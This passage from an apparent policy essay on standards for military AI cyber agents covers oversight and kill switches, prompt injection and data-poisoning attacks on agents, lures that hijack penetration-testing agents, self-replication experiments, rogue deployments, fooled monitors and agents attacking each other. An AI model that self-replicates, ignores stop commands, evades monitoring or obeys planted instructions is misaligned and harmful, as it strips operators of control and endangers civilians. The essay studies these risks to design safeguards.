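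The list is good, but a confidence threshold can't replace a permitted set. The agent in the migration example might have been 99 per cent confident, because the activity looked exactly like ransomware. The kill switch stops only pending actions, so reversing completed ones depends on the undo function. SecODD's rule that authority lapses when a rollback rehearsal fails would be worth adding. The Army selected Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the pilot, which is worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. The Army could use the pilot to collect measurements that SecODD lacks, such as the rate of false isolations and the time needed to reverse them.

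DISA has a more gradual plan. Brian Hermann, who runs its cyber acquisition, wants to automate 75 to 80 per cent of what a defensive operator does in a day. At first, AI would write rules for responding to threats and people would approve them. As operators became comfortable with the results, some rules would take effect immediately, MeriTalk reports.

Human approval of single actions means little when there are too many to review properly. Approving rules instead avoids much of this problem, because an analyst can spend an hour on a rule that then runs 10,000 times. Any mistake in the rule is repeated each time, so she should first test it on old network records to see what it would have blocked. Her review loses its value in the later phase if new rules start running before she has read them.

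Hermann said that the Defense Department isn't ready to let AI make defensive decisions independently at scale, partly because of accreditation, the formal approval to operate on a government network. Officials can examine and approve a program with a fixed configuration. But Hermann wants systems that learn from the department's data and adapt to new threats, and these may make different decisions a month after officials examine them. He also worries that opponents could poison or hijack such systems.

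MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats* reports that another DISA official, Alex Hornberger, the technical director for cyber acquisition, argued at a conference for automating routine security work. It also quotes a Splunk adviser at the same event who wanted to keep a person involved because some automated responses "could actually cause some damage". Splunk sells security software, so his warning went against his company's own interest.

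### What carries over to offence

The US Army is planning an offensive cyber tool that "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to a project page quoted in Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents about the tool, ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command programme "primarily focused" on offensive missions. The documents define neutralising a target as disabling it temporarily or completely, or deleting it. Operators can give the agents initial triggers that determine what they attack and where. The agents are then meant to report back as little as possible and destroy themselves when they finish. In a scenario shown to vendors, an agent on a laptop finds other devices on the network and builds copies of itself for them.

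It isn't publicly known whether the programme has produced a working tool, and the command didn't answer Biddle's questions about preventing unintended damage. Eubank's statements about human control concern current work, so they don't contradict a plan for a future weapon. But his process relies on people watching and correcting agents, and they can do little of that when an agent is designed to stay silent.

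A permitted set works as well for offence as for defence, since an order already limits targets, times, data and actions. The rule that widens the set is riskier in offence because an army can check a warning sign on its own network against several sources, while an offensive agent may have only what it finds on the opponent's machines.

The probability of an override falls sharply. If an agent contacts its operators once a day, at no particular hour, and its attack takes ten minutes, the chance that a contact falls within the attack is

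10 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 per cent.

An agent is harder to stop when many copies of it are running. If each of 20 copies has a 95 per cent chance of receiving a stop command, independently of the others, the chance that all of them receive it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Agents that keep running after contact is lost are a separate danger.

Because an override is so unlikely, humans have to exercise nearly all their control before the harmful action. An agent could survey the network silently and then contact its operators once, before it disables anything. That message might reveal the agent to the defenders. If commanders can't accept that risk, they should approve only a mission whose worst result would still be lawful, because nobody will be able to correct the agent later.

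Rollback is the hardest part to transfer from defence to attack. Defenders own the machines, hold the backups and can rehearse. Attackers have none of these advantages on someone else's network, though they can choose a reversible effect, such as locking a database instead of deleting it. Even then, the owner may wipe the machine or rebuild it from old backups, which the attacker can't undo. An agent that destroys itself after the attack can't undo anything. The Army's definition of neutralising treats temporary disabling and deletion as options for the same tool. A standard should instead require separate approval for deletion, and a way to restore temporarily disabled systems that still works after the agent is gone.

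Logging is also harder when an agent runs alone. Operators can keep a record outside the target network as long as the agent's commands pass through software they control. If the agent runs alone and then erases itself, investigators may have only the initial order and the victim's account, and the victim may have reasons to leave things out.

### "When in doubt, halt"

Stopping when uncertain is not always the safer default for a defensive agent, because it can leave an intruder in place. Suppose that users would lose four hours of work if a server were disconnected, and 100 hours if an intruder were left on it. If disconnecting the server prevents the larger loss and the chance of a real intrusion is p, users lose 100 × p hours on average when it stays connected, so disconnecting is better whenever p is above 4 per cent. If a convoy is about to depart and needs the server, an outage might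 do as much harm as 60 lost hours, which would raise the threshold to 60 per cent.

An agent that is 10 per cent sure of an intrusion should therefore act in the ordinary case and hold back before the convoy leaves. It may be able to estimate p, but the harm from a wrong decision depends on what the unit is doing that day. Commanders have to set values for that harm in advance for important systems and keep them up to date. A single rule to halt when in doubt would get one of the two cases wrong, and opponents could exploit it by creating doubt on purpose.

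Halting an agent also passes its work to people. The analyst who could review 20 proposals an hour would have to handle the problems that prompted all 180, without the agent's help. A sudden halt across a large network could leave it almost undefended at the height of an attack.

SecODD's halt state is better designed than a plain off switch because the agent keeps a minimal set of low-risk functions. An operator must be able to trigger the halt through at least two independent channels, and halting must reduce the agent's authority without giving attackers new ways in. Existing firewall blocks could stay in place, fixed rules could keep quarantining known malicious files, and the agent could still raise alerts and propose actions. Units would need to rehearse this state with normal night-shift staffing.

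An offensive agent that is still surveying a network can usually halt with less risk to its own side than a defensive agent can, because it isn't protecting that network. It may still leave behind accounts and tools that someone else could use. Once the attack has begun, stopping the agent and ending the harm are separate actions, so the order for the operation has to provide a command for each. For example, if staff learn that the attack has shut down a server used to dispatch ambulances and they send only a stop command, the agent stops but the server stays off.

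## Resistance to manipulation by the opponent

A stop command or target check that works in every rehearsal may still fail against an opponent who looks for a way to defeat it. Reliability scores cover ordinary conditions and chance faults. Robustness is how well a system meets its requirements when an opponent who can study it and try again after each failure is trying to make it violate them.

### Chance faults and chosen ones

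Suppose an agent misreads one machine name in 1,000 and attacks the wrong machine. On a network of 1,000 machines, it would make about one such mistake by chance. An opponent who discovers which name causes the error can give every machine that name, and the agent then fails every time, although its error rate on ordinary names hasn't changed. The opponent will also try to make separate barriers fail together, so nobody can simply multiply the barriers' failure rates as fuze engineers do.

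Low averages offer little comfort for another reason. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to turn 13 models against their users. They hid instructions in emails, code and web pages, and usually had to keep the model's final answer from revealing the attack. Every model failed at times, from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 is

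1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the contestants could see more of the agent's task than an enemy normally would. But an enemy may need to succeed only once, and can reuse an attack that works.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Two of the defences let through as little as 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95 per cent of the adapted ones. Passing a fixed test is therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand an opponent who adapts.

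### How an opponent can turn an agent

An opponent can manipulate an agent before it enters service by getting false examples into its training data. The agent might learn to ignore any machine with a certain marking and behave normally otherwise, so testers who don't know the marking would probably miss the fault. A huge training set doesn't necessarily prevent this. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), poisoning models of very different sizes took almost the same number of false examples, though the largest trained on 20 times more clean data than the smallest. Those models were small by current standards. An army that retrains its agents on records from its own network is training them partly on what intruders did there, so it should first check where each record came from. It should do the same for notes that an agent keeps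 from one mission to the next.

An opponent can also plant instructions in something the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this works because a language model has no built-in boundary between its instructions and other text. It predicts what comes next from all of it together. An agent that sorts office email occasionally encounters hostile text, but an offensive agent works on machines where the enemy could have written everything it reads.

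Decoys are fake systems or files that attract intruders. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had an AI model plan decoys for 40 vulnerable web applications. Their software moved any visitor it identified as an attacker to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of the 40 real applications without decoys and five with them. The researchers had designed the decoys around that model and those tasks, so their second test, on 20 new applications, is stronger evidence. In that test, ARTEX, an attack framework that spies and criminals have used in real intrusions, broke into 15 applications without decoys and none with them.

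In about half of its runs with decoys, ARTEX's attack succeeded only against a decoy. It also reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those cases, it labelled another item in the same report as a decoy. A commander relying on such a report might believe they had silenced a headquarters that was still sending orders. Staff therefore need to confirm an agent's results with an independent source.

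Decoys work on people too. *Rouxii* (2026) cites research in which decoys cut attackers' chance of finding a real weakness by about 22 per cent. In another study, with 130 professional testers, just hearing that there might be decoys reduced the testers' progress. Agents can learn to spot decoys. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), the agent Rouxii identified decoys built with open-source software in 97 per cent of cases when its instructions listed the clues, and in 19 per cent otherwise. Defenders can respond by changing the clues.

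Decoys can also catch the wrong agent. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small laboratory study, found that a legitimate AI agent with a valid key used a planted one instead, and the system cut the agent off. Closing the real weakness stopped all 20 attempted thefts, with or without decoys. The decoys mainly helped to identify the attacker. The result is a warning for armies that put agents and decoys on the same network, but the study used small models and only one target, so it can't establish how often this would happen.

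Finally, an opponent may steal the agent, test attacks on it in private until one works, and then use that attack against the copies still in service. The opponent may also be able to read the agent's target list and limits, and the tool could spread to others. In the scenario for the US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme, agents build copies of themselves on enemy devices, so anyone who found a copy before it destroyed itself could take it. If operators kept the model on their own side and placed only simple programs on the target network, anyone who found those programs would gain much less.

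### Turning penetration-testing agents on their operators

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli et al., June 2026) examined 12 popular open-source agents for penetration testing. All are built to break into a system on their own, without inside knowledge of it. Each has a worker, which runs commands and interacts with the target, and an orchestrator, which directs the worker and holds the passwords. Most of the agents keep the worker in a container, a sealed-off environment on the operator's machine.

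The researchers played the target's owner and controlled only the target. They left lures that looked useful for the agent's job and contained no planted instructions. In the main test, they ran every combination of ten of the agents, six leading models and three lures once. In 176 of the 180 runs, or 97.8 per cent, the agent ran the researchers' code on its own side. In the other four, the model refused to begin the penetration test. The agents had guardrails and a warning that the environment was untrusted, and they inspected the lures before using them.

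From there, the researchers could turn all 12 agents against targets they chose. In ten cases they also got some access to the operator's machine, and in at least eight they took full control of it. Three tools had no container, and in others the worker had more privileges than it needed. Where a tool had rules against out-of-scope targets, the orchestrator checked only the commands it passed on, so code already running in the worker could ignore the rules.

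The team works for Cracken, a company that sells penetration-testing software, so it has an interest in showing that free tools are insecure. For the main test, the team rebuilt the agents in a common framework, and none of the agents was military. A cyber command may well isolate its agents better. But the models' tendency to run something useful-looking from an enemy's machine didn't depend on the tool they were used in, so a military agent using the same models could have it too.

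### Whether containment also prevents accidents

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that designers should assume an enemy will take control of the worker. The worker should hold no secrets and reach the outside world only through a gateway that the agent can't alter. The orchestrator should treat everything the worker sends back as hostile. They argue that a system that stays contained under attack is also safe against accidents, because a false belief or a bad plan can lead an agent to the same unsafe actions as an enemy can.

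Safeguards against manipulation can also prevent accidents. A gateway that blocks a civilian telephone company's address does so whether an enemy lured the agent there or the agent misread its order. But defending against attacks is not enough where an accident can cause harm that an attack would not have revealed.

A tester who plays the enemy will try to steal passwords or reach the operator's machine, but has little reason to make the agent shut down a hospital on his own side, which is one of the most serious accidents. Accidents can also have causes outside the attacker's control. If an officer types a wrong address into the list of permitted targets, a gateway that works correctly will still let the agent act against that address.

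The design also does little to prevent harm inside the permitted area. The researchers consider the worker expendable and see limited benefit in restricting individual commands there. This approach protects the operator but not a clinic whose records are on a permitted server, because the worker can delete them without crossing any boundary. The researchers concede that a hijacked worker could still do damage within its network limits, and that nobody has a reliable automatic check for false entries in an agent's memory.

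Testing a system under attack can replace accident testing only for the harms that a barrier blocks. A standard should require testers to try to cause every harm it forbids, including harms that no enemy would want.

### How well defences against planted instructions hold

The newest evidence comes from Google DeepMind. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, built 100 scenarios in which a model works for a user and meets planted text that asks for an unrelated action. The attackers were 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per scenario. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, the targets resisted in the following percentages of scenarios:

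| Model under attack | First 150 attempts | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 |

The last three are open-weight models, which an armed force can run on its own closed networks. The result also depended on the attacker. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash led the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios. A model's robustness can therefore fall simply because attackers improve. Human testers would have missed this, since attacks from the public contest now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models.

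The planted actions were mostly harmless, so a model that refuses to do obvious damage might do better in practice. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off Google's defences outside the model. In a different set of scenarios with those defences on, a similar attacker still succeeded against an older Gemini model in six of 80 cases within 25 attempts.

Rules that software enforces outside the model look more promising. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on Progent, a program that controls which tools an agent may use and how. Progent cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack adapted to it succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time, though one handmade attack is a weak test. Progent also lowered the agent's score for useful work on messaging tasks from 47.5 to 20.8 per cent. *AutoDojo* (2026) adds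 some support for Progent's resistance to adapted attacks. It tested five defences that had almost stopped a fixed set of attacks, and adapted attacks weakened all of them except Progent.

David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He advises designers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can, and to limit the damage this could cause. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the task may not suit a language model. He also recommends giving a model that processes someone's text no more privileges than that person has. An offensive agent processes text written by the enemy, so applying this rule strictly would leave it unable to attack anything.

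A staff could come close to following the rule by splitting the work between two AI agents. The first would read the enemy's files and return only short fields in a fixed format, such as a program's version number. The second would propose actions without ever seeing the enemy's text. The enemy could still put false values in the fields, but inserting an instruction would be much harder.

### Published limits as hiding places

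Suppose a published standard forbids AI agents to access hospital systems. The rule protects patients, but an opponent could exploit it to shield military systems. The opponent could move a military server into a hospital's network, which would endanger patients, or leave it in the barracks and name it as if it were an X-ray archive. An agent that skips anything resembling a medical system would miss the server in either case.

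The law of armed conflict only partly forbids an opponent from disguising military systems as medical ones. Additional Protocol I bans the use of medical units to shield military targets. A hospital used for acts harmful to the enemy can lose its protection, but normally only after a warning that allows reasonable time to stop, and the rules on proportionality and precautions still apply to any attack. The ban on shielding deters states that care about the law, but others may ignore it. It also doesn't clearly cover false names, because a barracks server renamed to look like a hospital's doesn't use a medical unit. The separate ban on perfidy covers pretending to have protected status in order to kill, injure or capture an opponent, which may not include disguising a fuel database.

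Even without the standard, an enemy could disguise a military server as a medical system, since every armed force knows that the law protects hospitals. A published rule makes it more certain that the agent will stay away. Commanders can make the disguise less useful by applying the absolute limit only to agents. The agent would leave an apparent medical system alone and report it, and the staff would investigate. If the server turned out to be military and the law allowed an attack, a human team could carry it out. The enemy would still gain a delay, and a few hours may be enough to refuel its tanks.

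Governments could also publish the requirement that agents recognise medical systems by several independent signs and leave them alone, but keep the signs themselves classified. Security researchers distrust such secrecy, and Nasr and colleagues follow the usual practice of assuming that the attacker knows the design. Secrecy may still help a little. Kurakin and colleagues found that hiding Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning from a weaker attacker raised the model's resistance from 92 to 100 per cent. But an enemy can also learn the signs by experiment, for example by disguising several servers in different ways and watching which ones the agents avoid.

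The design should remain acceptable after the signs leak. If a sign can remove a machine from the target list but never add one, an enemy who learns the signs can protect his own servers but can't use them to make the agent attack a hospital. After a leak, the attacker loses some targets until the staff change the signs.

The army should keep secret any limits that protect only its own operations, because publishing them doesn't help civilians. An intruder who knows that a defensive agent can't isolate the fuel server without approval will target that server.

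## Loss of control and escalation

Loss of control is an operator's lasting inability to stop or redirect an agent. An agent that has misread its order, or that an enemy has turned against its operators, does limited harm if they can shut it down. A single action outside the authorised scope is not in itself loss of control, because the operators may still be able to stop the agent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far out of scope, but the models ran on OpenAI's own computers, where staff could switch them off. An agent can also be out of control while staying within its scope, for example if it attacks only listed targets but ignores every stop command.

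A standard that refers to a "lasting" loss of control needs to specify how long that is. An agent designed to contact its operators once a day is out of reach for up to 24 hours at a time. A standard might allow three days without contact for an agent that only reads files, but only a few minutes for one that can delete them.

### Dubber and Lazar's argument

In June 2025 Dubber and Lazar argued that military cyber agents could cause a catastrophe without being more intelligent than people. They complain that AI safety researchers describe loss of control vaguely, as a problem of future superintelligence, while military ethicists concentrate on physical robots. Their own argument rests on four claims:

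1. AI can already do nearly everything an autonomous attack requires.
2. States have reasons to build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water supplies.
3. Software has none of the supply limits that eventually stop a physical weapon.
4. Once an agent has spread copies of itself, nobody can be sure of having removed them all.

If all four hold, one faulty agent could become a permanent threat to the services people live on.

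### Whether the capabilities exist

Dubber and Lazar went through the seven steps of the Cyber Kill Chain, a model of an intrusion developed by the defence company Lockheed Martin. They found AI tools that could complete each of the first six steps alone or nearly so. The tools were weakest at the last step, carrying out the mission itself, and Dubber and Lazar found no reliable system for directing the other tools towards a goal. They considered this an integration problem that engineers would solve.

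Events have mostly supported the claim that AI agents can carry out long cyberattacks without human help. AI agents did most of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign, and two OpenAI models later solved AISI's hardest cyber range. Between those two events, the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, found that AI systems still could not reliably carry out such attacks on their own. According to TechInformed, it described agents that lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. The range results weaken that finding, but the ranges had no active defenders. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, call for tests against active defenders, which cost more and depend on the defenders' skill. Until someone publishes such tests, the claim is well supported only for undefended networks.

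### Why states would build such agents

Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim their agents at power and water systems, because a state that can threaten another's supply can put pressure on it. They also think a small state without nuclear weapons might want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates by itself if an attack kills the country's leaders or cuts it off from the network. Rivalry would then push states to deploy agents before testing them fully.

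States are interested in offensive agents. The US Army plans minimal human oversight for ECHOTRIBBLE, and according to Just Security, the American government is probably open to private companies running long AI operations on its behalf. But neither is evidence that anyone is building autonomous agents to attack power stations, and the dead hand is an analogy with nuclear weapons rather than a known programme.

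Threatening a city's electricity works as coercion only if the other side believes the attack will stop when it gives in, and a state that can't recall its AI agent can't promise that. Governments that want to coerce therefore have a strong reason to keep control of their agents. A dead-hand system is an exception, because it is meant to act when nobody is left to give orders.

### What an agent needs to keep running

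Software does have supply limits. An AI agent needs a computer with enough memory for its model, usually one with specialised chips called GPUs, and someone has to pay for the electricity. The agent can't carry hardware or electricity with it, but it may be able to use other people's without permission.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the loss-of-control risk for Palisade Research, an AI safety group. The researchers told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there.

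| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |

The highest figure, 81 per cent, is the share of runs in which Opus 4.6 installed another model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It is not a rate of self-replication, because Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights. The trend is more worrying than any single result, since Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs.

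In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, and it copied itself through a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. When the researchers tested the larger Qwen model one step at a time, its success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first machine to 9 and then 6 per cent at the next two.

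Each test server had one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly". On the open internet, an agent would first have to find poorly protected machines with suitable GPUs, which Air and colleagues consider the likely bottleneck.

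The supply limits are real but shrinking, and smaller models would need less hardware. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus, built by researchers from the University of Toronto and elsewhere, that runs its AI model on the GPUs of the computers it takes over. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small models might be months away from copying themselves onto cheap household devices. According to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), the models Anthropic tested struggled to complete the whole process. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the experiments were simplified and ran the controlling model elsewhere.

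Palisade's tests measured whether models can replicate when told to, not whether they would do it unasked. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) put 21 agents into simulated workplaces without instructing them to replicate. Air and colleagues report that over half of the models tried to when under pressure, and that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. The results may differ because the simulated workplaces gave agents control of a cluster of computers, where starting extra copies of a program is a normal way to handle a heavy load. The question of unprompted replication may not arise for a military agent, because copying itself is part of the agent's job in the scenario the US Army showed to vendors.

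### Whether anyone could recall the copies

An agent in one data centre is easy to shut down. Dubber and Lazar imagine one that has spread across the world, with its model divided among many machines that rebuild whatever defenders remove. They admit that slow connections between the machines would make this difficult, and think it is a few years away. Nobody has demonstrated such a self-repairing agent, but ordinary copies of an agent could still cause trouble.

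Whether their number grows depends on how many working copies each one makes before someone removes it. Suppose a copy makes one attempt an hour and succeeds 19 per cent of the time. If defenders remove it after three hours, it makes

3 × 0.19 = 0.57 new copies on average,

and the copies die out. If it survives for ten days, the typical detection time that Air and colleagues cite for companies, it makes

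240 × 0.19 ≈ 46.

Real servers would be harder to break into, and the supply of suitable machines would run out. Still, the speed of detection can matter as much as the agent's skill.

Experts disagree about how quickly a self-replicating model would be detected. O'Reilly thinks that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. Dubber and Lazar point to thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that nobody noticed in time. Both can be right, because some networks have attentive staff and others have none. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thinks a model as powerful as Mythos needs too much computing power to replicate at present. For now, the most likely runaway agent is a medium-sized model running on neglected machines. It would be hard to eradicate but would fall well short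 of the catastrophe described in the argument.

### The IAPS study

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examined a more capable kind of agent in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026). IAPS defines such an agent as one that runs whole campaigns against well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision. It must at least match ten experienced hackers who have several months and up to $1 million. It must also keep itself going by finding computers and money, coordinating its copies and avoiding shutdown.

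IAPS estimated when this might become possible from the length of the tasks that models can complete with 50 per cent reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 could complete software tasks of about 6.5 hours. A month of work is roughly 192 hours, or 4.9 doublings away. At seven months per doubling, models would reach that length in late 2028, and a separate measure of cyber skills gives 2030. Air and colleagues cite a more recent doubling time of about four months, which would move the first date to the summer of 2027. All these dates assume that 50 per cent reliability is enough. At 80 per cent, GPT-5.2 managed only 55-minute tasks, and a real operation has steps that an attacker can't repeat after a failure.

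The study describes three routes to loss of control. An agent may pursue goals its operators didn't intend, an enemy may seize or manipulate it, or several agents may interact in ways nobody planned. Some of the study's examples don't amount to loss of control as defined here. An agent that spreads from a military network into hospitals has left its scope, but its operators have lost control only if they can't call it back. IAPS thinks early agents would probably fail to stay at large, because they would run out of money or computing power, or their goals would drift. It expects little warning before this changes.

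An armed force could also lose control of an agent before deploying it. METR studied how four AI companies use unreleased models internally. According to a summary by podcast host Robert Wiblin, METR concluded that the models had the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments, meaning copies that work towards goals the company doesn't share. An armed force that trains agents on its own computers faces the same risk.

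IAPS recommends that governments track what such agents can do, share incident reports, pay for new defences, protect essential services, and tighten access to advanced models and computing power. If governments deploy agents themselves, IAPS recommends that they fund research into ways of disabling the agents and have senior officials approve risky operations based on a written risk assessment.

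One of the study's technical proposals is to send a second AI model with the agent to monitor the agent and destroy it if it misbehaves. This might catch tampering when no human is in contact. But a prompt that fools the agent may also fool the monitor, so the monitor shouldn't be the only way to end an operation. The study acknowledges that many of its safeguards are immature or untested.

### Escalation without loss of control

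Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. An AI agent can cause escalation even if it follows its orders and stops on command.

The other side may misread what the agent is doing. Armed forces increasingly use the same satellites and networks for conventional and nuclear missions. Suppose an agent enters a network to copy supply schedules, and one of the servers also carries missile launch warnings. If the owner discovers the intrusion during a crisis, it may fear that someone is trying to disable its warning system before a nuclear strike. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, so there may be no time to ask. IAPS is much less worried about attacks on banks or hospitals, because governments would have time to talk.

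History is fairly reassuring. Rival states have broken into each other's networks for decades with little serious escalation, and no government treated NotPetya as a reason for war. Agents could change this by making operations more numerous as well as less predictable. If one operation in 1,000 touches a nuclear-linked system by accident, a state that runs ten a year has a 1 per cent chance of such an accident each year. With 1,000 operations, the chance is

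1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and nobody has published a real one. The shared networks exist, but the idea that an agent could set off a nuclear crisis through them is conjecture.

Automated retaliation is also conjectural. A cyber "dead hand" that retaliated without a human order would have to establish that an attack had happened and who was responsible. Damage to an undersea cable from a ship's anchor might look like an attack, and if an attacker worked through servers in a neutral country, the system could retaliate against that country. A standard can rule out automated retaliation by requiring a human to order every attack on another state's systems.

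There is some experimental evidence of AI agents attacking one another. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model the job of rewriting a shared program, each in a different programming language. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* reports that none of them knew about the others. Within four hours they had made self-replicating malware to use against one another, and they also shut down each other's processes and disabled accounts. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, the experiment mirrored behaviour that Anthropic says it has seen in real use. Nobody had told these agents they had an enemy, so two opposing military agents would start with more reason for suspicion. They could exchange many attacks before an officer on either side read the first alert. The experiment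 provides no evidence about whether their governments would then escalate as well.

The three Claude agents had the same owner, so the test resembles interference between friendly operations even more closely. Suppose one country's agent wipes a server from which an ally has been secretly copying orders for a year. The ally loses its source and may mistake the agent for an enemy's. Staffs can avoid such collisions by comparing target lists beforehand, but allies often hide their best access from each other, and an agent that chooses its own route may enter machines on neither list. A trusted office could hold both lists and disclose only whether the agent may enter a given machine, but the agent would have to check with the office before entering each new machine, which it can't do while out of contact.

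### Limits on copying, expiry and termination

Three requirements follow from the risk of loss of control, and each can cost an armed force its mission.

An agent should not copy itself unless the order allows it, and then only up to a fixed number and onto listed machines. Software outside the model has to enforce the limit, for example by requiring a permit from the operators for each copy. Commanders will object that defenders can end an operation by finding the only copy. Suppose each copy has an even chance of surviving until the attack and a 95 per cent chance of receiving a stop command, all independently:

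| Copies | Chance that at least one survives | Chance that a stop command reaches all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 97% | 77% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 60% |

The first few copies provide nearly all the benefit, and each additional copy makes recall less likely. In practice, extra copies help even less, because defenders who recognise one can search for the rest. The objection therefore justifies a few copies but not unlimited spread.

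Every agent should also expire unless its operators renew it. Stuxnet had an expiry date, but a late one. Shorter periods are safer, though an agent inside a closed network may then expire before it can act, wasting months of work. Separate deadlines for different abilities would reduce this loss. For example, the agent might lose the ability to delete or disable anything after six hours, and the ability to read files after a month. The agent shouldn't rely on the host machine's clock, since an opponent can set it back.

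Finally, operators need a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its cooperation or its usual command channel. The most dependable way is to run the model on their own computers and switch those off. But running the model remotely requires a connection to the target, which defenders can notice or cut and a closed network may not permit. An agent that carries its model with it needs a stop command instead. Operators can sign the command with a secret key so that an enemy who captures a copy of the agent can't forge it. The enemy can still block the command, so the agent should also stop when it has received no signal for a set time, although this lets an enemy end the operation by cutting the connection.

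Every agent must be designed either to continue or to stop when it loses contact with its operators. If it continues, the operators may be unable to stop it. If it stops, an enemy can end the mission by blocking communications. IAPS recommends that automatic shutdowns err on the side of termination, even though fewer operations would succeed. Suppose a fail-safe wrongly ends one mission in ten, and without it one mission in 1,000 would end in loss of control. Over 1,000 missions, the commander gives up about 100 to prevent a single loss of control. A commander could reasonably reject that trade if the agent can't copy itself and is confined to three listed machines, because the enemy could remove it by rebuilding them. If the agent can spread and destroy data, preventing one loss of control may be well worth giving up 100 missions.

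## Evidence that a system meets the standard

A commander can weigh 100 lost missions against one loss of control only with good evidence for both figures. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system will behave as required. For an AI agent, most of that evidence has to come from tests, because nobody can predict its behaviour by reading its code.

### Claim, argument and evidence

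Engineers document assurance in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), they keep it up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

Suppose testers run an agent 500 times on a cyber range and it never leaves its authorised scope. That record is evidence for the claim that the agent will stay in scope on operations. To link the two, the testers also need an argument for why the range resembles a real network and why 500 runs are enough. Reviewers who accept the record may still dispute the argument and the claim.

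*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on clear system boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing. An AI agent has none of these, because its reach depends on what its tools can connect to, its developers retrain it, and it may fail in new ways. A safety case for an agent therefore has to state exactly which version it covers and under what conditions.

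### A safety case for staying in scope

"This agent stays within its authorised scope" is too vague to test. Suppose an army unit wants an agent to respond to alerts on the unit's own network. It may read security logs and disconnect any of 4,000 listed laptops for up to an hour. It may not touch servers, open personal files or act outside the network. The unit could then make a more precise claim:

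> Version 7 of the agent, with its current tools and gateway, acts outside this scope on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the alerts it handles on this network.

That claim depends on several others.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of laptops is correct | A nightly comparison with the network's inventory | A server recorded as a laptop |
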